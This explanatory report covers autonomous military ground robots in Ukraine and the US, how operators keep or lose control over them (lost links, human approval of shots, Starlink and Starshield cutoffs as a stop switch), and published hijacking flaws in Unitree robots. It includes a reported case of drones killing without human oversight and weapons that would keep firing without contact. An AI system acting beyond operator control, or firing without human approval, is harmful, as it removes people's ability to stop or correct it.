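The robot probably drove itself for only part of the 17 hours. The newer TerMIT 2.0 has a top speed of 15 km/h, according to Mezha's *Tencore представила оновлений наземний дрон TerMIT 2.0 з удвічі кращими характеристиками*, so it can use up its 40 km range in under three hours. If the brigade used that version on one charge, the robot averaged at most 2.4 km/h and must have spent much of the time waiting. Missions of this length aren't unusual. dev.ua's *The Termit ground robot rescued two soldiers near Kostyantynivka* describes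 an earlier rescue that took 16 hours, and an Achilles operator with the call sign Veselyi told LB.ua that missions can last up to a day and a half.

Veselyi said AI KIT helped on stretches with difficult terrain and an unstable link. This suggests the software drove parts of the trip and a person drove or supervised the rest, but nobody has published how the 17 hours were divided.

The kit runs on the robot's battery, even during stops. Tencore hasn't published how much power the kit needs, but if it needed 50 W, it would use 850 Wh in 17 hours. By the earlier estimate for the original TerMIT, that is enough energy to drive the empty vehicle about 11 km.

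AI KIT is spreading quickly. Tencore had given military units more than 20 kits by the time it announced a batch of 210. Together, these would equip less than 6% of the about 4,000 ground robots the company has delivered. The bigger change came on 4 December, when Tencore announced that every new TerMIT 2.0 would have the kit as standard, according to LB.ua. Tencore also plans to offer the kit to other manufacturers and, in spring 2027, to present a version with more memory for larger AI models.

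In its announcement of 4 December, Tencore calls the kit an "intelligent operator assistance system" that helps hold a route and reduces the crew's workload. This description is more modest than the headlines of two days before, which called the mission "AI-controlled", and it fits Veselyi's account better.

### A 20 km route scanned in advance

The "Lava" regiment of the Ukrainian National Guard's Khartiia ("Charter") corps made navigation easier for its supply robot by mapping the route first. Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* reports the regiment's own account. One robot drove the route and scanned it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to produce a 3D model. A second robot then made the supply run, using the model to navigate and cameras to identify the road, its edges and any obstacles. Apex AI developed the software. The operator could still change the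 route and set the speed for each section.

A map helps most when GPS fails. A robot that works out its position only from its own movements builds up an error. If the error were 1% of the distance travelled, the robot would be 200 metres off after 20 km, which is enough to miss a road. With a map of the route, it can recognise places and correct its estimated position.

But a scanning robot first has to get safely along all 20 km. Shelling can change the ground afterwards, and robots using the route then have to rely on their cameras to deal with whatever the model doesn't include. Scanning is worth the effort if the unit uses the same route many times, though a regular route is also easier for Russian drone pilots to watch.

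UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* reported that the robot made the trip "without operator intervention", but according to the regiment, a person drove it for one stretch of 1.4 km and it covered the other 93% of the route without operator control. Those 18.6 km came in at most two pieces, so the robot's longest run without an operator was at least 9.3 km, which is impressive on a front-line road. If the link had been down when the robot reached the 1.4 km stretch, it might have got stuck there.

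The regiment hasn't explained why the operator took over. The takeover would indicate a limit of the software if the reason was a broken piece of road, but might not if it was a threat from drones or a change of plan.

Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* that the software freed the crew to watch for mines and Russian drones. When the link drops, the robot has no one to watch for these threats or take over the driving.

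Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, wants the operator to become a "dispatcher" who looks after several robots at once. By a rough estimate from the trial, if each of five robots needed a person 7% of the time, at random moments, two or more would need help at once only about 4% of the time. Jamming would invalidate this estimate because it could make all five need help at once.

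### RACER and the test at Fort Knox

RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) is a DARPA programme that has developed off-road driving software since 2021. The US Army knew before the programme began that remote control would limit its robots. According to MilitarySpot, RAND ran a tabletop exercise in 2020 set in the Baltic states in the 2030s. In the baseline scenario, crews could control their robots only when they had a direct line of sight and there was no electronic attack.

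DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes software that can run on any vehicle with suitable sensors and needs neither GPS nor a mapped route. It predicts the terrain beyond what its sensors can detect, much as a driver assumes that a road continues over the top of a hill. If the evidence is unclear, the vehicle becomes more cautious. The programme's manager, Stuart Young, says that retraining the software for a new kind of terrain used to take weeks and now takes a day.

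DARPA has published more about RACER's driving than either Ukrainian unit has about its own robots' driving. In late 2023, two research teams tested the software, without practice runs, on military land in Texas where it had never been used. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports over 30 successful runs with nobody aboard, on courses of 3 to 10 miles. The vehicles covered more than 150 miles (241 km) at up to 30 mph (48 km/h), and did as well at night as by day. In November 2025, soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise in California sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. Young said a robot could do work that takes human scouts 12 or 15 km into enemy territory.

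The test at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026 added weapons. US European Command had asked whether such vehicles could look for enemy forces ahead of its troops, according to Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*. (Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* attributes the request to European allies, which is probably a misunderstanding.)

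OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which retells an army article, gives the most detailed account. The test began with a simulated warning from satellite images. An operator assigned the mission to four vehicles, three of which carried drones. The operator only had to mark a grid along a passable corridor to set a route, and the vehicles used their own sensors to find a way through.

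One vehicle went ahead while the others waited. Halfway up a hill it detected a possible target, stopped and waited for orders. Two more moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away. The last vehicle then came forward as the first reached the top.

The operator received each detection as a cropped image and had to approve any attack. Jason Gregory of DARPA said the movement, detection and tracking were autonomous, "but they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger".

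A person still decides whether to fire, but the software strongly influences that decision. The operator judges the objects the software has picked out and may never learn about the ones it missed. A tight crop can also leave out context, such as a white flag or a group of civilians just outside the frame. Without figures for missed targets and false alarms, it is hard to know how well a person could judge from these images.

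DARPA planned another test in December, this time with soldiers giving their opinions. There are no known published results from it so far.

### How much do the "world firsts" prove?

Tencore claimed the first military operation with ground robots under AI control, while the Lava regiment made the slightly different claim of the first autonomous supply mission of its kind in combat. Tencore also became more confident over time. Katola (2026) points out in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that the company had called its summer mission only "maybe" the world's first in an interview published on 11 November.

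Forterra, an American company, may have done this before both. Its self-driving Lancers, which are converted all-terrain vehicles, had been in Ukraine since October 2025. By July 2026, more than 100 of them had completed over 1,100 missions, according to The Next Web's *Over 100 US-built autonomous ATVs have been fighting in Ukraine* (2026). Ukrainian soldiers "mainly" drove them by remote control, so some may have driven themselves for part of a trip. Whether that would count depends on how much of the driving the software has to do, and neither claim sets a minimum.

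The Khartiia drive in Ukraine is good evidence that a robot can follow a mapped front-line route for many kilometres with little steering. It is weaker evidence that a robot can keep driving without contact, since the operator was evidently able to take over. The AI KIT mission, also in Ukraine, is better evidence on that point because Veselyi described an unstable link, but the available evidence does not include the distance or how often the operator stepped in. RACER has shown that software can drive fast over unfamiliar ground, but operators at Fort Knox monitored the vehicles' movements and communications from a room throughout, and there is no known public account of a RACER run in which testers deliberately cut the link.

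One successful mission is also weak evidence of reliability. A system that failed on half its missions would have an even chance of succeeding on its first. Units have used more than 20 AI KITs, so Tencore and the army must know about far more than one trip. The Ukrainian mission totals can't be used to judge the reliability of self-driving robots because they don't separate them from remotely controlled ones.

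DARPA's accounts similarly omit how often people had to step in and how many runs failed, even though one has a section headed "No Babysitter Needed". The agency presumably counts the interventions, since it wrote in 2024 that it wanted higher speeds at "lower intervention rates".

Such numbers can be published. In November 2026, a University of Maryland team won a DARPA contest in which drones and walking robots helped medics find casualties. The team controlled its machines manually for almost 40% of each run, although the machines could work autonomously, according to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*. The figure shows how much help a winning system can still need, although a contest on a training site isn't comparable to a supply run under fire.

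For the robots discussed here, the most useful missing numbers would be:

- how many missions the units attempted, and how many failed because of the software
- how often a person took over per 10 km, and why
- how long the robots drove with no contact at all, and how far
- how many obstacles, people and targets the software missed or misidentified.

### Stop or carry on?

The case for letting robots keep driving without contact comes from crews who lose robots. Veselyi explained that an operator who loses the video can't always control the robot properly, so it may stop in a dangerous place and never come back. Ground robots are slow and usually have to cross open ground. According to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*, one Ukrainian platoon commander spoke of three or four robots destroyed in a week, at prices from about $1,000 to $64,000 each.

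Driving on after losing contact saves robots only if those that keep going are less likely to be lost than those that stop. Suppose, using invented figures, that the link fails on 25 of every 100 trips. If half the robots that stop are destroyed, the unit loses 12 or 13. If they keep driving and 20% are lost, it loses five. But if the software drives them into mines or ditches so often that 60% are lost, it loses 15, more than if they had stopped. Nobody seems to have published the real rates.

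Self-driving also doesn't solve some of the problems that destroy robots. Forterra's vehicles have been lost after getting stuck in deep mud, where Russian forces can target them. A Ukrainian soldier who used them said the autonomy can't yet respond properly to an enemy in front of it. A Starlink antenna made these vehicles useful by improving the link, which suggests that even self-driving vehicles need a good connection. Tencore is also working on the link, and its TerMIT 2.0 has a digital radio, developed with the company HIMERA, that is meant to keep working under jamming, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Українська Tencore розробляє електромотор для наземних роботизованих комплексів*.

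If a robot keeps driving after losing contact, the operator can't stop it when something changes. In ten minutes, a TerMIT 2.0 at full speed would travel 2.5 km, and a RACER vehicle at 30 mph would travel 8 km. On a supply run, friendly soldiers might have moved, or the enemy might have captured the delivery point, in which case the robot would deliver ammunition to the enemy.

How much control remains depends on which part of the link has failed.

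| State of the link | What the operator can know | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Live picture, position and condition of the robot | Route, speed and whether it continues |
| Picture lost, commands still arriving | Position, if the robot still sends it | Can order a stop or a new route, but can't see to steer |
| Completely lost | Last position, planned route and programmed rules | Nothing until contact returns |

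Even in the last case, the crew could use an aerial drone to watch the robot, and perhaps to destroy it if it were heading somewhere dangerous. Without one, they can only estimate where it is. A robot moving at up to 15 km/h when contact failed could be anywhere on the next 5 km of its route 20 minutes later, if it kept to that route. A detour around an obstacle would make it harder to find.

Once contact is lost, the operator can therefore influence the robot only through instructions given beforehand. A crew could tell the robot to wait two minutes for the signal, then go back to the last place where it had one, and continue only if that failed. The crew could also set a time limit or a line the robot must not cross. There is no known public description of whether AI KIT offers such settings. Brave1 is funding supply robots that can return to base or keep moving when they lose contact,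 so more than one approach is likely to reach the front.

The best choice also depends on the cargo. A robot carrying food can wait under trees for an hour without much harm. The choice is much harder for evacuation, which the Lava regiment sees as a possible next use for its software. If the robot stops, a wounded soldier may lie in the open under Russian drones. If it carries on, nobody can redirect it, and its software may not recognise an ambush. The same platoon commander says some wounded soldiers already refuse to be carried by robots.

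The rule programmed into robots for losing contact would matter even more if an outage, such as a satellite cut-off, hit many of them at once. If they all stopped, a whole sector would be left without supplies, but if they kept driving, they would continue deliveries for a while with nobody able to change their orders.

### Driving on and firing on

A robot can be programmed to keep driving but hold fire when it loses contact. At Fort Knox, the vehicle could attack only after an image had reached the operator and an approval had come back. If the link had failed between those steps, the vehicle could have kept moving but should not have fired.

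This separation depends on software, which somebody can change. It also doesn't cover an approval given just before the link fails. The operator may approve a target and then notice a child beside it too late to cancel the shot. The Pentagon's 2012 rule on lost communications had the same limit.

With some weapons, driving and firing are hard to separate. If a robot loaded with explosives, like those that captured a bunker in 2025, were programmed to drive to a set of coordinates and explode, it would carry out the attack even after losing contact. If detonation needed a separate command, losing contact would leave the robot at its destination with live explosives. The TerMIT 2.0 can also carry a module that lays anti-tank mines. A robot that kept laying mines without contact could cause deaths later. There is no public evidence that AI KIT controls explosives, minelaying or guns, but it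 is now standard on a vehicle that can carry all of them.

People still made all attack decisions in Ukraine, according to a CSIS report summarised by The Decoder in April 2026. An account that emerged in June casts some doubt on that. It describes a test near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, around mid-2024, in which aerial drones switched to a "Terminator mode" reportedly killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the story as unconfirmed. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero, an American officer, told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* that systems that can decide on their own when to fire already exist, but he would not say whether anyone had used them in a real operation.

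Firing may in some ways be easier to automate than driving. Mike McGinty, who heads the British robot maker DCE, told Business Insider that an aerial drone stands out against the sky, while a dark line on the ground could be a hole, a log, a shadow or a person lying down. The American exercise in August 2026, in which a self-driving pickup truck shot down drones while clearing mines, fits this pattern. An officer involved called the trucks "semi-autonomous" and the anti-drone systems "autonomous", according to Military Times. If the turret did fire without approval, losing the link would not have stopped it.

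## Starlink and the power to cut a robot's connection

Many ground robots in Ukraine get their commands through Starlink, a satellite internet network run by the American company SpaceX. SpaceX can therefore disconnect a robot remotely. In February 2026, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government cut off Russian users. In October, an unannounced speed limit disrupted Ukraine's own drones.

### Why ground robots carry satellite terminals

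A satellite link lets operators control robots beyond the short range of ground radio. A Russian soldier who operates the Kurier robot said in TASS's *Ground-based robotic systems immune to EW when controlled via satellite* (2026) that "we can go anywhere" in dry weather and under a clear sky. The soldier didn't name the satellite network. Starlink connects Ukrainian evacuation robots in places with no other network, according to VietNamNet's *Hé lộ cách Nga khai thác internet vệ tinh Starlink*.

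Satellite links are also harder to jam from the ground. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown* explains that a Starlink terminal points its signal up at the satellites, while a ground jammer transmits roughly parallel to the surface.

Driving a robot by camera requires a link that can carry live video. At an assumed 2 megabits per second, the video from a 17-hour mission comes to about 15 gigabytes. Russia's Gonets satellites can carry only short text messages, according to Kolomychenko's *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (2026).

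Starlink also has a shorter delay than satellites in higher orbits. Gazprom, the Russian gas company, sells internet access through satellites about 36,000 km up. A picture sent through them takes about a quarter of a second to reach the operator, and a command takes as long to go back. A robot moving at 15 km/h travels two metres in the time both take. Starlink's satellites orbit at about 550 km, which cuts the signal's round-trip travel time to around a hundredth of a second. Other parts of the network add more delay, and Air&Cosmos' *Connectivité sur le front* reported complaints in January 2026 that the delay was still far too high.

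Some vehicles have more than one link. The Ukrainian firm Drone Fight Group has fitted three Humvees with a remote-control kit called Kaban, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine's army is turning Humvees into remote-controlled vehicles connected by Starlink*. Starlink is the main link, with analogue video and radio as a backup. If every link fails, the Humvee stops.

### February: approved terminals only

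Starlink has never been officially sold in Russia, but Russian units bought terminals through other countries and registered them to front men. In late 2025 they began attaching terminals to attack drones. On 27 January 2026, a drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026).

SpaceX acted within days, and by 31 January terminals in Ukraine were losing their connection above a certain speed. The Insider gives the limit as 90 km/h, Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* as 75 km/h, and the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka as 72 km/h. According to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026), a terminal rebooted if it exceeded 90 km/h for two minutes. The limit may have changed, or units may have measured it differently.

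The speed limit was a stopgap, and the lasting measure was a "whitelist" of approved terminals. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced it at the start of February. According to *Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, owners had to submit the number on the terminal's box, the terminal's identifier and their Starlink account number, or whichever of these they had. Communications officers entered military terminals in the army's Delta system. Businesses applied online, and civilians had to bring identity documents to a government service centre.

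The first batch covered every terminal submitted for verification by the end of 3 February. Later applications could take up to 48 hours, according to *How to complete Starlink verification* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, and owners could not check whether a terminal was on the list. SpaceX blocked every terminal that was not on it, though owners could still register a blocked terminal to get it working again. The ministry declined to explain who would run the database or how to appeal.

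Starlink traffic in Ukraine dropped sharply on 4 February and then stayed at 25–30% of its earlier level, according to Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection*. Some of the lost traffic was Ukrainian. Tetiana Chornovol, a Ukrainian officer, wrote that the shutdown had left two combat positions without communication (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*).

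The effect on the fighting is harder to measure. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 a day over the following week. The Insider gives an average of about 180 a day for January and February, so the drop was a return to near-normal levels after an unusually heavy day rather than a collapse in Russian attacks.

Ukrainian forces also regained ground in the south, more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week by one calculation and 49 by a more conservative one. NATO officials credited the Starlink shutdown, but Ukraine had also moved large numbers of troops to the area.

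Ukrainian officers also disagreed about the shutdown's effect. Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* reports that Beskrestnov, the defence minister's adviser, called it a "catastrophe" for Russia, while the chief of staff of Ukraine's Azov Corps saw "nothing noticeable". The evidence seems to best support Kolomychenko's view, which was that Russian command would become inefficient rather than collapse, because troops still had radios and cables.

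The shutdown most clearly affected drones that used Starlink. Rubikon, the Russian unit that had regularly published videos of strikes far behind the front, posted none in the post-shutdown period that The Insider examined.

Russian ground robots also became harder to use, as many crews had to move closer to steer them. But Russia evidently found ways to keep using them without reliable Starlink access. On 10 March, the commander of Ukraine's Signum battalion said Ukrainian forces had destroyed about two dozen so far, according to Euromaidan Press. By late November, Ukraine's drone units had hit more than 4,000 that year.

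Russia also tried to get terminals approved under false names. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, accused two agents of registering 76 terminals for Russian intelligence, partly with forged passports. When investigators find such a registration, they can have the terminal blocked, as the SSU reported in another case.

### October: a speed limit on Starshield

The speed limit still applied to approved Ukrainian terminals. Volodymyr Stepanets, who runs a Ukrainian community of Starlink users, told Oboronka that SpaceX could not, for technical reasons, lift the limit for those terminals alone. Oboronka's report appears in Greek on ot.gr.

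Ukrainian units therefore put more of their fast drones on Starshield, the Starlink version for governments and armies, which has stronger encryption and had no such speed limit. The Pentagon had moved about 3,000 terminals in Ukraine to Starshield by the end of 2024, according to LB.ua's *Наскільки Сили оборони України залежні від Starlink і які альтернативи є натомість* (2026). Those are a small share of the roughly 200,000 Starlink terminals in the country, but they include the ones on its most important drones.

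On the night of 13–14 October, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection when moving fast. Ukraine's Defence Ministry had no warning, and its sources put the limit at 160 km/h, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Starlink restrictions complicate work of interceptors*. Some units lost contact at as little as 72 km/h. At 110–120 km/h, the link could drop for 10 to 20 seconds, during which a drone flies 300 to 670 metres without anyone in control.

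The drones that strike Russian supply lines were among the worst affected. Their strikes fell to between a half and a third of their previous level within three days, according to data from Ukraine's drone forces reported by ot.gr. The limit also kept Ukrainian interceptor drones from catching Russia's jet-powered attack drones.

Full speed returned on 24 October, after ten days. Ukraine's Defence Ministry recorded a stable connection at speeds above 400 km/h that morning, according to Kyiv Independent's *Starshield operations restored to speeds of more than 400 km/h*. But Ukrainian units say the limit came back on 10 November over Russian-occupied territory, Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* reports. It was still in place on 2 December, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*.

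Nobody has accepted responsibility. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US government controls Starshield. Reuters' sources said the order came from inside the White House, while the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave it after talking to President Trump. SpaceX told Ukraine that it had imposed no restriction and that the cause was technical. Centrum.cz's *Rusové dostali volno díky americkému vypínači* (2026) reports that connections held at 180 km/h in the European Union but dropped at 161 km/h across the Ukrainian border, which makes a purely technical fault hard to believe.

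Some units told Oboronka that ordinary Starlink terminals also malfunctioned, which disrupted supply missions by bomber drones and ground robots. However, a soldier in the same report said ordinary Starlink worked normally on the first night. Ukraine's ground robots completed a record number of missions in October, so any disruption to them was probably local or brief.

### Why a slow robot can ignore a speed limit

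A TerMIT 2.0, which reaches 15 km/h, and DARPA's RACER vehicles, which reach up to 48 km/h off road, would both stay below the 72 km/h limit as well as the 160 km/h one. A converted Humvee might lose its link on a good road, but its operator could prevent that by slowing down.

This is why ordinary Starlink remained useful for ground robots after February, although it no longer worked well for fast drones. Mint's article describes the ordinary service as effectively limited to static uses, which overlooks these slow vehicles.

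A speed limit on Starlink terminals could in principle be low enough to disconnect ground robots. To disconnect the Droid, the gun robot that held a position for 45 days, the limit would have to be below 7 km/h. That would also disconnect moving trucks and ambulances, and even a soldier jogging with a terminal.

Withdrawing a terminal's approval cuts the robot's satellite link at any speed, including when the robot is waiting under a tree or parked at base.

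| Restriction | TerMIT 2.0 at 15 km/h | Humvee at 80 km/h | Strike drone at 200 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 km/h limit | Stays connected | Stays connected | Loses its link |
| 72 km/h limit | Stays connected | Loses its link | Loses its link |
| No service in an area | Loses its link there | Loses its link there | Loses its link there |
| Approval withdrawn | Loses its link everywhere | Loses its link everywhere | Loses its link everywhere |

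Losing the satellite link ends remote control only if the robot has no other link. An operator who was close enough could still control a Humvee with Kaban by radio.

### Who can disconnect a robot?

Ukraine's ministry asks for registration details that identify a terminal and its account, but not the machine that carries it. To disconnect a particular robot, somebody has to know which terminal is on it. The unit operating the robot can keep a record of this, but SpaceX might have to guess from the terminal's location and movements. Soldiers can also move a terminal from a robot to a trench.

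| Who | How | Can they pick out one robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Orders a stop or closes the connection | Yes, while the link works |
| Ukrainian army or government | Has the terminal blocked | Yes, if they know which terminal it carries |
| SpaceX | Blocks a terminal, limits speed or ends service in an area | Yes, under the same condition |
| US government | Puts pressure on SpaceX, or ends or changes a contract | Probably, with SpaceX's help |
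| Enemy with a jammer | Drowns out the satellite or GPS signal | Not reliably, since it affects other receivers in range |

The Ukrainian government and SpaceX share control of the approved list, but the public doesn't know whether either can overrule the other. SpaceX has more power in practice because it runs the network. It has decided where Starlink works partly by agreement with Kyiv and partly on its own, according to Militarnyi's *Starlink on Russian Drones*. Musk ordered a Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, according to Reuters' sources.

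The US government probably can't restrict the connection alone. An anonymous source told Oboronka that the Pentagon could not have imposed the October limit without SpaceX's specialists. But the government can let an agreement lapse. Ukraine's access to Starshield runs until April 2027 according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), or until the middle of that year according to Militarnyi's *Starshield Contract Expires in 2027* (2026). Ukraine's ordinary Starlink service also depends partly on the US government, because the State Department had to approve a possible $150 million sale to extend it, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Ukraine* (2025).

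Jamming is the crudest of the five methods. It works only within the jammer's range, and it can interfere with the signals of the army using it. None of the five methods is hijacking, in which an outsider gives the robot commands.

### Replacing Starlink

Radio is the most readily available replacement for Starlink on ground robots. Tencore planned to deliver TerMIT 2.0 robots with a digital radio from HIMERA, a Ukrainian company, under a government contract in 2026, according to Militarnyi's *HIMERA Developed Digital Radio Communication for Termit 2.0 UGV* (2026). Tencore's chief executive, Maksym Vasylchenko, said the radio was already working. His stated reason for commissioning it was to reduce the company's dependence on Chinese parts, not on SpaceX.

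HIMERA also makes repeaters, which receive a signal and pass it on, and a device that connects cameras and ground robots to a radio network. Its equipment keeps changing frequency in a pattern that looks random, so an enemy has trouble finding and jamming the signal.

An army with its own radios and repeaters doesn't need a foreign company's permission to talk to its robots. But soldiers or drones have to put the repeaters in place, keep them powered and protect them. Near Pokrovsk, Ukrainian drone operators have been hitting the antennas of the Wi-Fi bridges that Russia uses as a substitute for Starlink, according to The Insider.

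Other satellite networks keep the long range but have drawbacks of their own:

- HiSKY, an Israeli service, also works inside Russia, but a specialist has to be present during missions. According to Mint, Ukrainian forces used it in an attack on the bridge to Crimea.
- OneWeb, which belongs to the European company Eutelsat, has far fewer satellites than Starlink and more expensive terminals.
- IRIS², the European Union's planned network, won't be ready until 2029 or 2030, depending on the source.

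Mobile phone networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam. Mesh networks need expensive equipment and often delay the video. Makers would also have to rebuild many existing drones for a new network, which often means sending them back to the factory.

Most of these drawbacks matter less for a supply robot than for an interceptor drone. An operator can drive slowly or stop when the video lags, and a robot that shuttles along one road needs coverage only there. The price of a terminal is a bigger problem because units often lose robots.

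The owner of a different satellite network could also cut the robot's connection. Using two networks from different countries would help more than switching networks, because no single company or government could then disconnect the robot.

### A military weakness and a stop switch

Starlink is a clear risk for the Ukrainian army because an outsider can stop a robot in the middle of a mission, possibly with a wounded soldier aboard, for reasons unrelated to what the robot is doing. The October limit, which no crew could have prevented, came during a political dispute over peace terms and Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries.

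The same power is valuable to anyone worried about a robot that nobody can stop. Guards who cut off a charging station may have to wait a day or more for the robot's battery to run out. But a robot that needs a person to steer it will halt soon after it loses its only link, and nobody has to find or approach it. The February shutdown showed that SpaceX can disconnect enemy-held equipment on a large scale.

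Ukraine's ministry hasn't said how long it takes to remove a terminal from the list. If removal took up to 48 hours, as approval did, it would be too slow to stop a TerMIT 2.0, which can drive its full range in under three hours.

Whether disconnecting a robot stops it depends on what it does when it loses its link. A Humvee with Kaban stops, while a TerMIT whose AI KIT lets it continue without contact may complete its delivery. Continuing protects the army from a hostile company or a jammer. But anyone who cut the link to prevent a loss of control would then cause one, because the crew could no longer call the robot back.

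It would be difficult to program the robot to stop when SpaceX cuts its connection but carry on through jamming. Unless the terminal reports why it is offline, the robot's software can't distinguish SpaceX withdrawing its approval from a jammed signal or a thick tree overhead. An army could add a separate stop signal on its own radio frequency, but an enemy could jam that too.

Cutting the connection could still keep a self-driving robot from firing if each shot needed approval over the link, but it would not stop a weapon that chose its own targets.

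Using the switch also gives armies a reason to design around it. On 1 December, the Ukrainian maker Ptashka Drones presented a Starlink strike drone with a top speed of 140 km/h, just below the limit, according to TechRadar. Ground robots don't need to slow down, so their makers would instead have to prepare for a cutoff by adding backup radios or better self-driving software. A crew could still control a robot by backup radio, but one that relied on software alone might be beyond anyone's control.

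## Security flaws in commercial walking robots

Hijacking a robot can do more harm than cutting its connection, because a hijacked robot keeps working under the attacker's control. Requiring human approval for every shot gives no protection if the robot accepts that approval from an unauthorized person.

The best-documented cases involve four-legged and humanoid robots from Unitree, a Chinese company. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the security company Alias Robotics, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* that researchers often test Unitree's robots because they are cheap and easy to buy. The many published flaws therefore don't prove that these robots are less secure than others. By September 2025, police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing the Go2, one of Unitree's four-legged models.

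### The remote-access service in the Go1

In March 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that the Go1, an older four-legged model, came with an undocumented remote-access service. The service starts when the robot detects an internet connection, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*.

AHA!, a group that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported in *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) that anyone with a valid access key could take complete control of the robot. An attacker could also see through its cameras and use it to get into the owner's network from behind the firewall. AHA! noted that police and armed forces sometimes use these robots.

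Unitree received a first, unconfirmed warning on Twitter in December 2023. The researchers published their findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed the company the next day. On 23 March, Unitree cancelled the known key without announcing it. The service stayed on the robots, so a new key would make them accessible again, and AHA! advised owners to disable the service. It is unclear whether Unitree left it there deliberately. Companies usually use the service to access industrial equipment remotely, so carelessness is a plausible explanation.

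### A Bluetooth flaw that could spread

In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids. During setup, these robots use Bluetooth to receive the owner's Wi-Fi details. The messages were encrypted, but every robot used the same keys, and the software didn't properly check what it received. An attacker within Bluetooth range could gain root access, giving them unrestricted control of the robot's computer.

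The published demonstration only restarted a robot, but Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also plant software that steals data and prevents the owner from installing updates. The researchers called the flaw "wormable", meaning an infected robot could find others within range and infect them without human help.

The official record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), instead rates the flaw as not automatable, possibly because somebody has to get close to the first robot. Later demonstrations support the researchers' view on a small scale. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that a compromised robot at a hacking competition in Shanghai infected another that was not connected to any network. In 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, tested the spread of a newer attack on two G1s in the same room. No known demonstration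 has shown an infection moving through a larger group.

Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, nine days after they published the flaw, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

### What the G1 sends to its maker

A robot can also leak information while obeying its owner. For *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre examined a G1's software and recorded its network traffic. The robot connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting and reconnected within seconds if the connection failed. Every 300 seconds, it sent a report on its battery, joints, software services and computer load without telling the operator.

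These reports are about 4.6 kilobytes each and total only 1.3 megabytes a day. But the researchers also measured traffic of 1.03 megabits per second to one of the servers, which would be about 11 gigabytes a day if continuous. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure may describe short bursts, or the robot may have been sending something besides the reports.

It is unclear whether the G1 sends sound or video to the company. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) states in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* that the data includes both. The limited inspection described in the joint paper found software that could stream both but couldn't confirm that it did. The recording lasted ten minutes, long enough to capture only two or three reports.

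Even the battery data could be useful to an enemy. A rising charge level means the robot is on its charger, so a few days of reports would show when a patrol robot was away from its post.

The researchers informed Unitree before publishing. Unitree's September statement mentioned "network-related issues", but there is no clear evidence that the company stopped the reports. The joint paper calls the G1's security the most mature the researchers had seen in a commercial robot. That is hard to reconcile with some of its findings. Its comparison table lists the G1 as having no built-in secret keys, but the text describes keys shared by every unit. Alias Robotics develops the AI security software that the paper recommends as a defence, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

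### Faster takeovers and better repairs

In December 2025, Shipei Qu of the security firm DARKNAVY took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter. Qiao (2025) reports in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* that the robot stopped responding to its controller after about a minute, then rushed at the reporter on Qu's command, swinging its fist. The firm also took control of a four-legged robot from another Chinese company, Deep Robotics, in an hour.

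Such a takeover could look like an ordinary lost link to the legitimate operator. A crew expecting its robot to stop or return might wait for it to do so while somebody else drove it.

Qu's *Skynet Starter Kit* reports that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, combined with one in the robot's AI software, allowed full remote control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), a US government record, describes a flaw in the Go2 that lets an attacker plant code that remains after a restart.

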